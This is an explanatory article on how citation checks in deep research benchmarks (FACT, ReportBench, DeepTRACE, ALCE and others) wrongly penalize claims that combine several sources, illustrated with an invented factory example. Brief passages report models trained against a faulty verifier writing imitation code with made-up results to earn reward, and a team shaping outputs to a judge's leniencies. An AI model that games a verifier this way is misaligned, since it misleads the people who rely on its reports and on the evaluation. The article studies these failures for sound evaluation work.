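# How citation checks penalize claims that combine several sources

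## What a citation check tests, and which claims it can get wrong

A deep research agent is a program, built around a large language model, that answers a question by searching the web over many steps and then writing a report with citations. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) define the model as a language model with search tools. At each step it either thinks, calls a tool, cites or answers, and whatever a tool returns is added to the text the model works from. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reduces the common design to a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*, the page that launched the company's product in February 2025, gives a working time of 5 to 30 minutes and presents the ability to "cite each claim" as the selling point for demanding questions. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity now all have such a mode,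 and a podcast host put the same hard question to all four in TWiT's *Is AI Deep Research Worth the Wait?* (2026).

Citations let a reader check a report, but they fail often enough to need checking themselves. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of agents on investment research, reports that 10–20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. One report said that a British competition investigation into Amazon ended in February 2024, but the timetable on the regulator's page it linked to lists the closure under 3 November. Another gave the correct price for a corporate takeover but linked to a page that had never existed. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites an audit, DeepTRACE, in which citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80% across systems. When a model does the checking, figures like these reflect its mistakes as well as the agent's.

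Scores for overall quality can miss citation errors. Many benchmarks have a judge model score a report against a rubric, a list of written criteria. In *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, Wu (2026) split reports into single claims and found that strong systems can attribute claims to the wrong sources while their rubric scores stay stable. Citations therefore need a separate check. People can do it, but Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* that human evaluation is expensive and hard to reproduce. So developers use a verifier, a model or program that decides whether given sources support a claim. A claim here is any statement in a report that can be true or false, whether a whole sentence or part of one.

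A typical check has two steps, both shown in the prompts from *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how agents revise their reports. First, a model lists the verifiable claims in a passage, along with any web addresses the report cites for each. Then a judge model gets one claim and the text of one or more pages, and labels the claim "supported", "insufficient" or "contradictory". "Insufficient" covers weak support, missing key evidence and pages unrelated to the claim, so a careful conclusion that goes one step beyond its sources can get the same label as a claim that links to the wrong page.

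### What counts as support

Most citation checks test whether the cited text entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the text must accept the claim. Language researchers train models to decide this by taking a premise and a hypothesis and outputting 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if not.

Recognizing that a check must accept a claim can require background knowledge. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the example of a claim that water boils at 100°C and a document that puts the boiling point at 212°F. The two temperatures are the same, so the document entails the claim for anyone who can convert the units. MiniCheck-7B, a widely used verifier with seven billion parameters, rejected the claim. A much smaller verifier that writes out its reasoning first accepted it, although its reasoning at one point equated 100°C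 with 100°F.

Much of this work is based on a standard called "attributable to identified sources", which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A system produces a statement *s* and a set *P* of parts of a body of text, such as paragraphs from web pages. The statement is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would, "with a chosen level of confidence", affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The statement must make sense on its own before it is tested, so "He was 25" is first rewritten as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released". The test does not check whether *P* is itself right.

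*P* is a set, so the definition allows several sources. Rashkin and colleagues say that a system may provide several parts, and that reasoning over them, including arithmetic, can justify a statement. In one example, they add the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) to support the claim that *The Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. They list it as a hard case because the hearer has to know which three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim refers to the theatrical editions.

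Their experiments were narrower than their definition. Each item came with one document, one news article or one table, and the instructions told raters to accept an output only if all of it could be "directly inferred from the source". The raters reached moderate to high agreement, which is good evidence that people can apply the test to a single source but doesn't establish how well they would agree when the support is spread over several. The definition also doesn't specify how strict the hearer is, so two raters can both apply it properly and still disagree about the films.

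### One plant, four reports

Take an invented factory. According to Report A, the plant employed 400 people in 2020. According to Report B, it employed 300 in 2024. Report C repeats the figure from Report B. According to Report D, the owner installed an automated production line in 2022. An agent with all four reports in front of it might write:

- "Employment at the plant fell by a quarter between 2020 and 2024."
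- "Automation probably caused the fall."

The sentence about the quarter is a synthesis claim, meaning that several sources together entail it but none does alone. Report A has no figure for 2024 and Report B has none for 2020, but together they entail that 100 of 400 jobs were lost. A single-source check tests a claim against one cited source at a time, so it finds no support in either report. A joint check can find the support because it tests the claim against all its cited sources together. Report C could replace Report B, but citing C in addition to B adds no evidence.

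The sentence about automation is an inference claim, a conclusion that the sources make reasonable but do not entail. All four reports could be accurate even if the plant shed its workers because it lost a big customer in 2023. The agent could also write a restatement, which only repeats what one source says, such as "The plant employed 300 people in 2024". A restatement passes either kind of check.

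Claims that draw on more than one source come in at least five kinds, and they differ in whether the sources entail them.

| Kind of claim | Example | Do the sources entail it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts joined by "and" | The plant employed 400 people in 2020, and its owner installed an automated line in 2022 (Reports A and D). | Yes |
| Deduction through a shared entity | A Danish-owned plant employed 400 people in 2020 (Report A and a company register that lists a Danish owner for that year). | Yes, if both sources mean the same plant |
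| Comparison or calculation | Employment fell by a quarter (Reports A and B). | Yes, if both figures count the same workforce |
| Generalization over many sources | Factories in the region shed workers (reports on ten of them). | Only if the sources cover everything that the wording covers |
| Explanation | Automation probably caused the fall (Reports A, B and D). | No |

In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) make similar distinctions for the top two rows. Their benchmark separates answers that rest on a single citation from three types that need several: independent facts, facts with an entity in common, and chains in which one fact leads to the next. They leave mathematical reasoning to future work, which is a large gap because the unit of checking matters most for calculations. A verifier can split an "and" claim and find a source for each half,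 but it can't do this with "fell by a quarter" because no part of that claim appears in either report.

Honest mistakes happen when a writer overlooks the conditions in the table's last column. If Report A counts everyone on the payroll and Report B counts only full-time staff, the subtraction is correct but the conclusion does not follow. The judge's prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that compares research reports with one another, addresses this with an instruction to keep all conditions, scale, dates, denominators and qualifications.

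Generalizations are harder to classify because the answer can depend on a single word. Rao and Callison-Burch quote the claim that, according to customer reviews, a restaurant's food is subpar. The supporting document contains several complaints, including one about a broth that was the "least flavorful". "Several reviewers complained about the food" clearly follows from the document. "Customers find the food subpar" follows only if the complaints are representative of the reviews, which a reader has to judge. Counting sources can also mislead. In the Report C example, "two reports put the workforce at 300" is literally true but suggests more independent evidence than exists.

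Sources do not entail the explanations drawn from them, and explanations are often what the reader wanted. King (2026) recalls in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that in 1986 Don Swanson linked published evidence on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had connected the oil with the syndrome. His hypothesis was new, so no single paper could support it. A check that demands entailment would pass each of Swanson's premises but reject his conclusion, unless he had worded it as only a possibility.

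One line in the *CompareDR* prompt marks the boundary well: "Joint evidence may support a claim, but do not infer missing premises." In the plant example, this rule allows the claim of a fall by a quarter. It rules out the sentence about automation, which needs at least the added premise that the new line did work people used to do. Under the same prompt, a source that supports only one component of a claim counts as partial support, so the synthesis claim would be rated "partial" against Report A alone.

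### When the verdict becomes a reward

A citation check can also be used in training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes several reports on the same question, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and an update makes the policy more likely to write what scored well. GRPO, a common method, compares each report's reward with those of the other reports in its group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives a report's advantage as the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

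Suppose a policy writes four short reports about the plant. Two contain the synthesis claim, and two restate Reports A and B in separate sentences. The only reward is a single-source check that gives 1 for full support and 0 otherwise, so the restating reports get 1 and the synthesizing reports get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which makes the advantages +1 for restating and −1 for synthesizing. Training then pushes the policy towards restatement just as strongly as if the synthesis claims were fabricated. Real reward schemes dilute this effect. Shao and colleagues, for example, score reports mainly with rubrics and add a citation reward as an auxiliary term.

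A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false rejection occurs when it calls a supported claim unsupported, such as the fall by a quarter in the example above. In evaluation, this makes a good report look careless. The other error is a false acceptance, where the verifier passes an unsupported claim such as "the automated line cost 100 people their jobs" because all the words and numbers in it have some counterpart in Reports A, B and D. This leaves a real link attached to a conclusion that nobody has established. A verifier that rejects "automation probably caused the fall" has applied the entailment standard correctly, so any error there is in the choice of standard.

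Verifiers make both errors on claims with several sources. Hu and colleagues tested 25 evaluators, all models from 2024 or earlier, and found that they often labeled partly supported answers as supported. Without further training, GPT-4 was the best at spotting partial support, but its F1 score was only 0.52 (1 is perfect). With no examples in its prompt, it scored 0.685 on answers with a single citation and 0.451 on answers that needed a chain of facts. Training on the benchmark's own data raised most evaluators above 0.9 overall, though they still scored lowest on answers that needed a chain of facts, at 0.82 to 0.85.

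Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small verifier and categorized its errors. On general text, its most common error was accepting a claim because it shared words with the document, followed by failing to combine information from several sentences. On scientific claims, 41% of its errors came from overcaution, where it rejected claims unless the document spelled out every component. A larger verifier might make different errors, but their other finding applies to verifiers of any size. They examined 24,000 examples from nine standard datasets and found that most require only locating a matching passage, so a high score on these datasets is weak evidence of how a verifier will handle the plant example.

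Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude that model-based verifiers usually lean towards accepting, and that the structure of errors matters more for training than their rate. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of error structure by training small models to add decimal numbers with a deliberately faulty verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used a certain formula mark, the models stopped using the mark and eventually performed about as well as with a sound verifier, though they took longer. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models wrote imitation code with made-up results, and their true performance fell to almost nothing.

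A single-source check keeps rejecting correct claims that combine sources, however the model words them, because every wording of "fell by a quarter" needs both reports. The easiest way for the model to earn the reward is then to leave the comparison out. False rejections are harmless in arithmetic, where the model can write the same correct answer in a different notation.

Making the verifier more lenient is also risky. A judge that accepts "automation probably caused the fall" based on Reports A, B and D may also accept "the automated line cost 100 people their jobs", and a rubric that rewards specific findings would favor the second sentence.

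## Testing each claim against one source at a time: DeepResearch Bench and similar benchmarks

Four benchmarks published in 2025 use single-source checks to score the citations of deep research agents. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 100 research tasks from 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. A judge model rated the quality of the agents' reports against reference reports, and a separate procedure called FACT checked the agents' citations.

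### How FACT scores a report

FACT first uses a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to turn the report into a list of pairs, each containing a statement and the web address it cites. If several statements cite the same page for exactly the same fact, the judge keeps only one, so an agent gains nothing by repeating itself. This rule only merges statements that share a page, so a sentence that cites two pages stays in the list as two pairs.

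Next, a tool downloads the text of each page, and the judge answers "support" or "not support" depending on whether that text contains sufficient evidence for the statement. If a report has *U* pairs and the judge supports *S* of them, the report's citation accuracy is *S*/*U*, or 0 if it cites nothing. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. It also reports effective citations, the average number of supported pairs per task, to measure how much verifiable information an agent gathers.

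In the plant example, Report A puts employment at 400 in 2020 and Report B puts it at 300 in 2024. Suppose an agent restates each figure in a separate sentence and cites the matching report. FACT extracts two claim-source pairs and marks both as supported. Now the agent adds the synthesis claim, "Employment at the plant fell by a quarter between 2020 and 2024", which is more useful to the reader, and cites both reports for it. This adds two pairs, but neither report has both figures, so a judge that follows its instructions rejects them. Citation accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, and the number of effective citations stays at two.

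The penalty grows with the number of sources. Suppose a report contains 90 correct restatements with one citation each, plus the generalization that factories in the region shed workers, which cites ten sources, each about a different factory. No source about a single factory can establish a regional trend, so all ten claim-source pairs fail. This one well-founded sentence lowers the report's accuracy from 100% to 90%. If FACT counted claims instead of pairs, the loss would be about one percentage point.

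An agent could avoid the penalty by leaving the citations off. FACT only examines cited statements, so leaving "fell by a quarter" uncited would bring the plant report back to 100%. The reader would then have to guess which figures the calculation used.

The published results fit the idea that FACT penalizes synthesis, but they don't establish it. Among the four deep research agents tested, those from Google and OpenAI scored highest for depth of analysis (48.50 and 45.25) and lowest for citation accuracy (81.44% and 77.96%). Perplexity's agent had a citation accuracy of 90.24% and a depth score of 39.39. Du and colleagues attribute its higher accuracy to better recall of what the retrieved pages contained. Another possible explanation is that deeper reports contain more claims that no single page supports. Four agents and no breakdown of the rejected claim-source pairs are too little evidence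 to decide between these explanations. Only about a fifth of the pairs from Google's and OpenAI's agents failed for any reason, which limits how large the effect could be.

Du and colleagues also compared the judge with human raters on 100 pairs. The judge agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. This is good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash can apply the test, but it can't show whether the test itself is flawed, because the raters judged the same statement–URL pairs. A careful person who had only Report A would also reject the claim of a fall by a quarter.

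### The same rule in three other benchmarks

*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to write literature surveys on the topics of 100 published surveys. A model extracts the cited statements, and its prompt includes the rule "duplicate the statement for each URL" for citations with several web addresses. For each copy, the model searches the page for supporting content, compares the statement with what it found, and answers true or false. The match rate is the share of true answers. In Report A, the search would at best find the figure for 2020, which does not establish a fall, so both copies of the synthesis claim would fail.

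This rule works poorly for literature surveys. The published surveys that ReportBench is based on have 153 references on average, and Li and colleagues note that many of these support the same or overlapping statements. A sentence about a trend across a dozen papers is normal in a survey, but ReportBench would test it against each paper separately.

ReportBench checks uncited statements differently. Two Gemini models with web access each check the statement three times, under instructions to analyze information from multiple sources, and the majority of the six verdicts decides. The claim about a fall by a quarter could therefore fail with its citations and pass without them, unless the extraction step discards it as "analysis". OpenAI's agent scored 78.87% on cited statements and 95.83% on uncited ones, and Google's scored 72.94% and 92.21%. These gaps don't measure the single-source penalty,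 because the two groups contain different statements and the uncited ones are checked for truth, wherever the evidence comes from.

A synthesis claim can also lose points on a three-level scale. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a scale in its benchmark, DeepResearch-ReportEval. When a claim cites several sources, the benchmark scores it independently against each: 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. The average support score is the mean over all claim-source pairs, and the strong support rate is the share of pairs that score 1. Under the benchmark's prompt, a page gives partial support if its relevant information is insufficient to confirm or deny the statement. Reports A and B both fit this description, so the synthesis claim gets 0 twice.

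The prompt also allows a "reasonable inference from multiple information points", as long as they are all on the same page. If one newspaper article gave both employment figures, the claim that employment fell by a quarter would score 1, even though only the number of pages had changed and not the evidence. Even "automation probably caused the fall" might pass as a reasonable inference from an article that also mentioned the new production line. The check is therefore more lenient than entailment when the evidence is on one page, and stricter when it is spread across several.

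The middle score mixes sound and unsound claims. "The automated line cost 100 people their jobs" would also get 0 against Reports A, B and D, since each contains something relevant but not enough. This makes the benchmark's results hard to interpret. The average support score equals the share of fully supported pairs minus the share of unsupported ones, so the two published figures are enough to work out all three shares:

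| System | Full support (strong support rate) | Partial support | No support | Average support score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% | 0.49 |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% | 0.55 |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% | 0.42 |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% | 0.46 |

Gemini comes last on full support but also has the fewest pairs with no support. If many of its partial scores belong to synthesis claims, ranking it by strong support rate is unfair. But those scores could equally come from sentences that overstate their sources, and Fan and colleagues don't separate the two.

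Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, ran 303 questions through public search and research systems. For each answer they build two matrices, with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. A cell in the citation matrix is 1 if the statement cites the source. A cell in the support matrix is 1 if a judge model finds that the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. For a plant report with two restatements and the synthesis claim, and with all four reports in its source list, the support matrix looks like this:

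| Statement and its citations | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed 400 in 2020 (cites A) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Employed 300 in 2024 (cites B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fell by a quarter (cites A and B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The support matrix cannot record that A and B support the last statement together. A statement whose row is all zeros counts as "unsupported", so a third of this report's statements are unsupported, and DeepTRACE classes any share of 25% or more as problematic. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose cell in the matrix is 1, here two out of four. Citation thoroughness divides the same two correct citations by the total number of 1s in the matrix, giving two out of three. The thoroughness score is below 1 because the report doesn't cite Report C, which only repeats Report B.

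Another measure, source necessity, is the share of listed sources that an answer needs to cover all its supported statements. In a report that contained only the synthesis claim, neither A nor B would count as necessary, although the claim depends on both. Dropping the citations helps under FACT but not here, because the row of zeros remains.

DeepTRACE's prompt lets the judge choose full, partial or no support, but the matrix allows only two values. Counting partial support as 1 would mark the synthesis claim as supported, but also the claim about 100 lost jobs.

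The plant reports score as follows under all four benchmarks if the judge applies the rules correctly and counts only full support.

| Measure | Two restatements | Synthesis claim alone | All three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACT: citation accuracy | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| FACT: effective citations | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ReportBench: match rate | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepResearch-ReportEval: average support score | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
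| DeepResearch-ReportEval: strong support rate | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepTRACE: citation accuracy | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepTRACE: unsupported statements | 0% | 100% | 33% |

Real reports are probably less exposed than this one. In DeepTRACE, GPT-5's deep research mode averaged 1.4 citations per statement, the most of any research system tested, yet it also had the highest citation accuracy, at 79.1%. The judge must therefore have accepted most of its citations on their own. The judge is not very reliable, though, since its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels on 100 checks.

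### How often verifiers reject good citations

Verifiers also reject claims that a single source does support. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, measured this on 208 pairs from SciFact, a human-labeled collection of scientific claims and passages. They tested five verifiers, including a small model trained to judge attribution (AttrScore-3B) and a standard entailment model (DeBERTa-NLI).

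| Verifier | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's citation judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The false rejection rate ranges from 10% to 75%. AttrScore-3B has the lowest rate, but it accepts almost half of the unsupported claims. Its prompt was also the one that did best on these same 208 pairs, although the model performed similarly on 802 others, accepting 94% of the supported claims and rejecting 48% of the unsupported ones.

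Much of the difference comes from each verifier's cutoff for accepting a claim. Three of the five give graded scores, and Goo and colleagues found that these three separate supported from unsupported claims about equally well when their cutoffs are set to catch the same share of unsupported claims. A developer can therefore reduce false rejections by moving the cutoff, but this increases false acceptances.

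The choice of verifier greatly affects how well an agent appears to perform. Goo and colleagues applied all five verifiers to the same set of answers, which four open models had written with and without research tools. The most lenient verifier rated about 3% of citations as unsupported, and the strictest about 18%. They attribute much of the increase to false rejections. Two papers that report unsupported rates of 5% and 15% may therefore be describing equally careful agents.

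Verifiers also disagree about which citations are bad. On 300 cited sentences, three of the verifiers agreed well on what was supported (0.90 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect) but poorly on what to flag (0.27 to 0.30). The published shares imply that AttrScore-3B flagged 13 sentences and GPT-4o flagged 20, with only five in common. Strictness can't explain the small overlap, because the two flagged similar numbers of sentences. Agents trained against these two verifiers would learn to avoid rather different sets of sentences.

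In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested more recent judges. They started from a long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. For example, they changed one sentence to describe the Taylor series as a finite sum, although the cited textbook defines it as infinite. The report contained 624 claim-source pairs. For each pair, eight judges decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, for a total of 1,248 decisions per judge. Six models, including two of the judges, proposed the correct labels, and a human reviewed every label.

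On factual support, the judges wrongly rejected between 18.3% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47.0% (GPT-OSS-120B) of good citations. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini also accepted more bad citations, about 14% compared with about 2% for GPT-OSS-120B. Across all eight judges, even the subtlest planted errors led to rejection about 86% of the time. Leung and colleagues conclude that developers should worry more about overly strict judges than about missed fabrications.

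They also warn that training a model with such judges could make it hedge too much or cite too little. They did not train a model to test this, but FACT's scoring would encourage a model to cite less for synthesis claims. Their results come from a single report in which only 18.4% of the pairs were supported, so the rates may differ on ordinary reports with fewer errors.

Neither study isolates synthesis claims. Goo and colleagues define support as a relation between a claim and a single passage, and they leave to future work whether all the cited evidence together justifies a claim. Some of their verifiers split the passage into overlapping windows of 600 characters and accept the claim if any one window supports it, so two facts at opposite ends of a page can't jointly support a claim. The answers they audited probably include synthesis claims, because the tasks require several papers,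 but nobody labeled those claims as such.

Leung and colleagues give the judge one web page per decision, and none of their 19 types of planted error involves combining sources. To test factual support, they ask the judge whether the page contains the specific numbers in the claim, so a strict judge could reject "fell by a quarter" even if the page gave both employment figures. The labels they use to score the judge also apply to single pages, so a judge that checked this claim against Report A and rejected it would get credit for a correct answer.

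The false rejections in both studies are therefore mistakes on claims that one source was enough to support. A single-source rule also rejects, by design, claims that combine several sources.

### The case for checking one source at a time

Benchmarks use single-source checks partly because they cost less. DeepTRACE needed about 80,000 support verdicts, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not have afforded to pay human annotators for them. Du and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it was cheaper than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly as accurate. Leung and colleagues found that their most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, yet the two judges' scores on factual support were statistically indistinguishable.

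Checking one source at a time saves less over a joint check than these figures suggest, because a judge reads about as much text in three calls with one page each as in one call with three pages. The main benefit is that each call is easier. The tests by Hu and colleagues suggest this, since GPT-4 scored better on single-citation answers.

Reading one page at a time also prevents some false acceptances. Report D mentions no job losses, so a judge that reads only that report has none to attribute to the new production line.

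Checking each link separately also shows which citation is at fault. When Li and colleagues inspected failures by hand, they found that OpenAI's agent had credited a training method to "Kulkarni et al." and linked to a paper that describes the method but has no author of that name. Gemini 2.5 Pro had linked to a page that does not exist. A joint check of a sentence with five links would show only that something was missing, and it might miss a bad link if the other four were sufficient. ALCE, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues that popularized the joint check, needs a second measure to catch superfluous citations.

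Developers can use such verdicts to repair citations. When a citation fails in Goo and colleagues' system, a keyword search ranks the other passages the agent retrieved, and the verifier tests the best match before the system moves the link to it. On 1,375 test questions with known answers, the search ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. On real agent outputs, however, most claims that deserved a flag had no supporting passage among those retrieved. The system marks such claims as unverified and leaves them for a person to review. A synthesis claim would get the same mark because no single passage can support it.

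The last argument is that a reader can open a link and look for the claim on the page. This works well when the claim restates the source. To check "fell by a quarter", however, a reader has to find 400 in Report A and 300 in Report B, then calculate the drop. The two reports together support the claim, but a single-source check marks both citations as faulty, so the developer looks for errors that aren't there.

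## Testing all cited passages together: the ALCE benchmark

The ALCE benchmark (Gao et al., 2023) avoids this problem because its verifier checks each sentence against all its cited passages combined into one text. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE*, a 2025 paper on evaluating answers that draw on text and video, contrasts ALCE with the ARGUE framework, in which every cited document must support the full sentence. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) credits ALCE with formalizing citation recall and citation precision as automatic measures.

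ALCE takes about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The model under test answers from 100-word passages and may cite up to three of them per sentence. Gao and colleagues chose short passages because people can check them more easily than whole web pages.

### Recall and precision

Let *s* be a sentence and *C* the set of passages it cites. ALCE checks citations with TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. The model's output φ(premise, *s*) is 1 if the premise entails *s* and 0 otherwise.

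- The **recall** of *s* is 1 if *C* contains at least one passage and φ(all passages in *C* joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* is **irrelevant** if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(the rest of *C*, *s*) = 1. In words, *c* can't support the sentence alone, and the other passages can support it without *c*.
- The **precision** of *c* is 1 if *s* has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

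ALCE averages recall over the sentences of a response and precision over its citations.

In the plant example, Reports A and B together entail the claim that employment fell by a quarter, so recall is 1 if the agent cites both. Neither report supports the claim alone, but both count as relevant because removing either one leaves the claim unsupported, so precision is also 1.

This assumes the verifier makes no mistakes. Gao and colleagues say their datasets don't cover mathematical or multi-step reasoning, so ALCE's results don't show whether TRUE can work out that a drop from 400 to 300 is a fall of a quarter.

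### Sources that repeat each other

Suppose the agent also cites Report C, which repeats the figure from Report B. Recall stays at 1, and the precision test gives these results:

- Report A can't support the claim alone, and B and C can't support it without A. Report A is relevant.
- Report B can't support the claim alone, but A and C can support it without B. Report B is irrelevant.
- Report C can't support the claim alone, but A and B can support it without C. Report C is irrelevant.

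Precision falls to 1/3. The formula removes one citation at a time, so it counts both B and C as unnecessary, even though removing both would leave no figure for 2024. If the agent had replaced Report C with the off-topic Report D, on the automated production line, precision would have been higher, at 2/3, because only D would count as irrelevant.

This penalty doesn't apply to restatements. Reports B and C each support "The plant employed 300 people in 2024" alone, so citing both gives a precision of 1. ALCE therefore penalizes redundant sources only when a claim needs more than one source. Gao and colleagues did not intend this. They explain that they don't require a minimal set of citations because people often cite redundant sources for credibility, and readers may welcome them on matters such as medical advice.

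Precision can fall to 0 even for a fully supported sentence. For example, "At least two factories in the region shed workers" might cite reports on three factories. Any two of the reports support the sentence without the third, so the formula marks all three as irrelevant.

Sources often repeat each other. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined 196 questions from MMDocRAG, a benchmark in which models cite text and images from long documents. In 52% of the questions, at least one required fact had two or more supporting candidates. They also hid only the annotated location of a fact from four models when the document gave the fact elsewhere too. Between 41% and 56% of the models' correct answers stayed correct after this removal but became wrong once every known copy was hidden. A single removal can therefore miss a source's contribution, and ALCE's formula makes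 this error when it counts a source as contributing nothing after removing only that source.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that ALCE wrongly penalizes citations that give partial support. In their example, a sentence has three citations, and the first passage supports part of the sentence, but the other two cover that part as well. TRUE outputs only yes or no, so it can't detect partial support. Gao and colleagues tried using ChatGPT to detect it, but the results were poor.

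ALCE's human evaluation shows that the resulting errors are common. Annotators accepted a citation if the sentence was fully supported and the citation supported at least part of it. By this standard, about a third of the citations that ALCE flagged as irrelevant were acceptable. ALCE also failed to flag about a quarter of the citations that annotators rejected. These errors partly cancel out, so the averages are more trustworthy than the individual flags. For ChatGPT's answers on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, average precision was 74.4 under ALCE and 76.6 according to the annotators.

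### Two ways to credit partial support

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used human annotators to audit four search engines that write cited answers. The annotators rated each citation as giving full, partial or no support, and then judged whether all the cited pages together fully supported the sentence. Precision is the fraction of all citations that count as supporting their sentences. Citations that give full support always count, while those that give partial support count only if the cited pages together fully support the sentence and no page does so alone.

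Reports A, B and C each give partial support and together give full support, so precision is 3/3. Liu and colleagues adopted the rule because "systems should not be penalized for aggregating information from multiple citations".

The rule becomes stricter when one source alone supports the whole claim. Suppose Report E states that employment fell by a quarter. If the agent cites A, B and E, only E counts, so precision is 1/3, although A and B contain the figures a reader would want to check.

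Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, found a definition that works with a yes-or-no verifier. A citation is relevant if it supports the sentence alone, or if some subset of the other citations supports the sentence only when that citation is added. Reports B and C each complete the support when added to A, so precision is again 3/3. Report D doesn't complete the support for any subset, so it remains irrelevant.

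The table shows the precision of the cases so far under each of the three definitions, again assuming that the verifier or annotator makes no mistakes. Recall is 1 in every row.

| Claim | Cited reports | ALCE | Liu and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by a quarter | A, B | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Fell by a quarter | A, B, C | 1/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Fell by a quarter | A, B, D | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
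| Fell by a quarter | A, B, E | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| At least two factories shed workers | Three factories, one report each | 0/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Employed 300 in 2024 | B, C | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |

With three citations, the new definition needs at most seven verdicts, one for each possible combination. ALCE also needs at most seven. With ten citations, the new definition may need as many as 1,023 verdicts, while ALCE needs at most 21.

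The formula Qian and colleagues printed is looser than their explanation because it leaves out the condition that the other citations can't support the sentence by themselves. Report D would therefore count as relevant simply because A, B and D together entail the claim. If their code follows the formula, the published scores are too high.

Those scores are hard to interpret in any case. GPT-3.5's precision on ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum, rose from 24.87 under ALCE's definition to 47.24 under the new one. But on another dataset, WebGLM-QA, all six fine-tuned models scored lower under the new definition. Scores for the same citations should never fall, because any citation that ALCE counts as precise also passes the new test. The two calculations must differ in some other way, so redundant sources may not explain all of GPT-3.5's gain.

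Qian and colleagues also changed recall to exclude uncited sentences that the retrieved passages don't support, since common knowledge and transitions need no citation. This creates a loophole, because it also excludes uncited, made-up claims such as "the automated line cost 100 people their jobs." They don't claim that their version of precision is better than ALCE's in general, because some uses need concise citations and others need comprehensive ones.

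Some later scoring rules still disadvantage claims that combine several sources. In *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for answers to questions about images, a sentence gets 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Recall scores all cited documents together, but precision averages their individual scores. The claim about the fall by a quarter would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, while a correct restatement would get 1 for both. The training reward in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) penalizes citations that repeat information from other citations.

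Developers adapt to such rules. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to generate fact-checking articles, which the team designed around the scoring procedure. The team preferred to cite one web address per sentence, because a second address that didn't support the sentence could lower precision. The team also noted that the judge, a model with one billion parameters, usually accepted short, literal sentences. A system built this way can state both employment figures, but it can't cite both reports for the fall between them.

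### How much text the verifier can read

A joint check works only if the verifier can handle the combined text. TRUE was trained on six datasets of short texts. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* that premises in four of them average 17 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words). A similar model they trained handled longer premises but became less accurate above 400 tokens. Three ALCE passages together contain 300 words, or roughly 400 tokens, which is near the limit of what such models handle well.

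Web pages are much longer, and many entailment models cut off input after about 512 tokens by default. If Report A comes first and fills that space, the joint check tests the claim against Report A alone.

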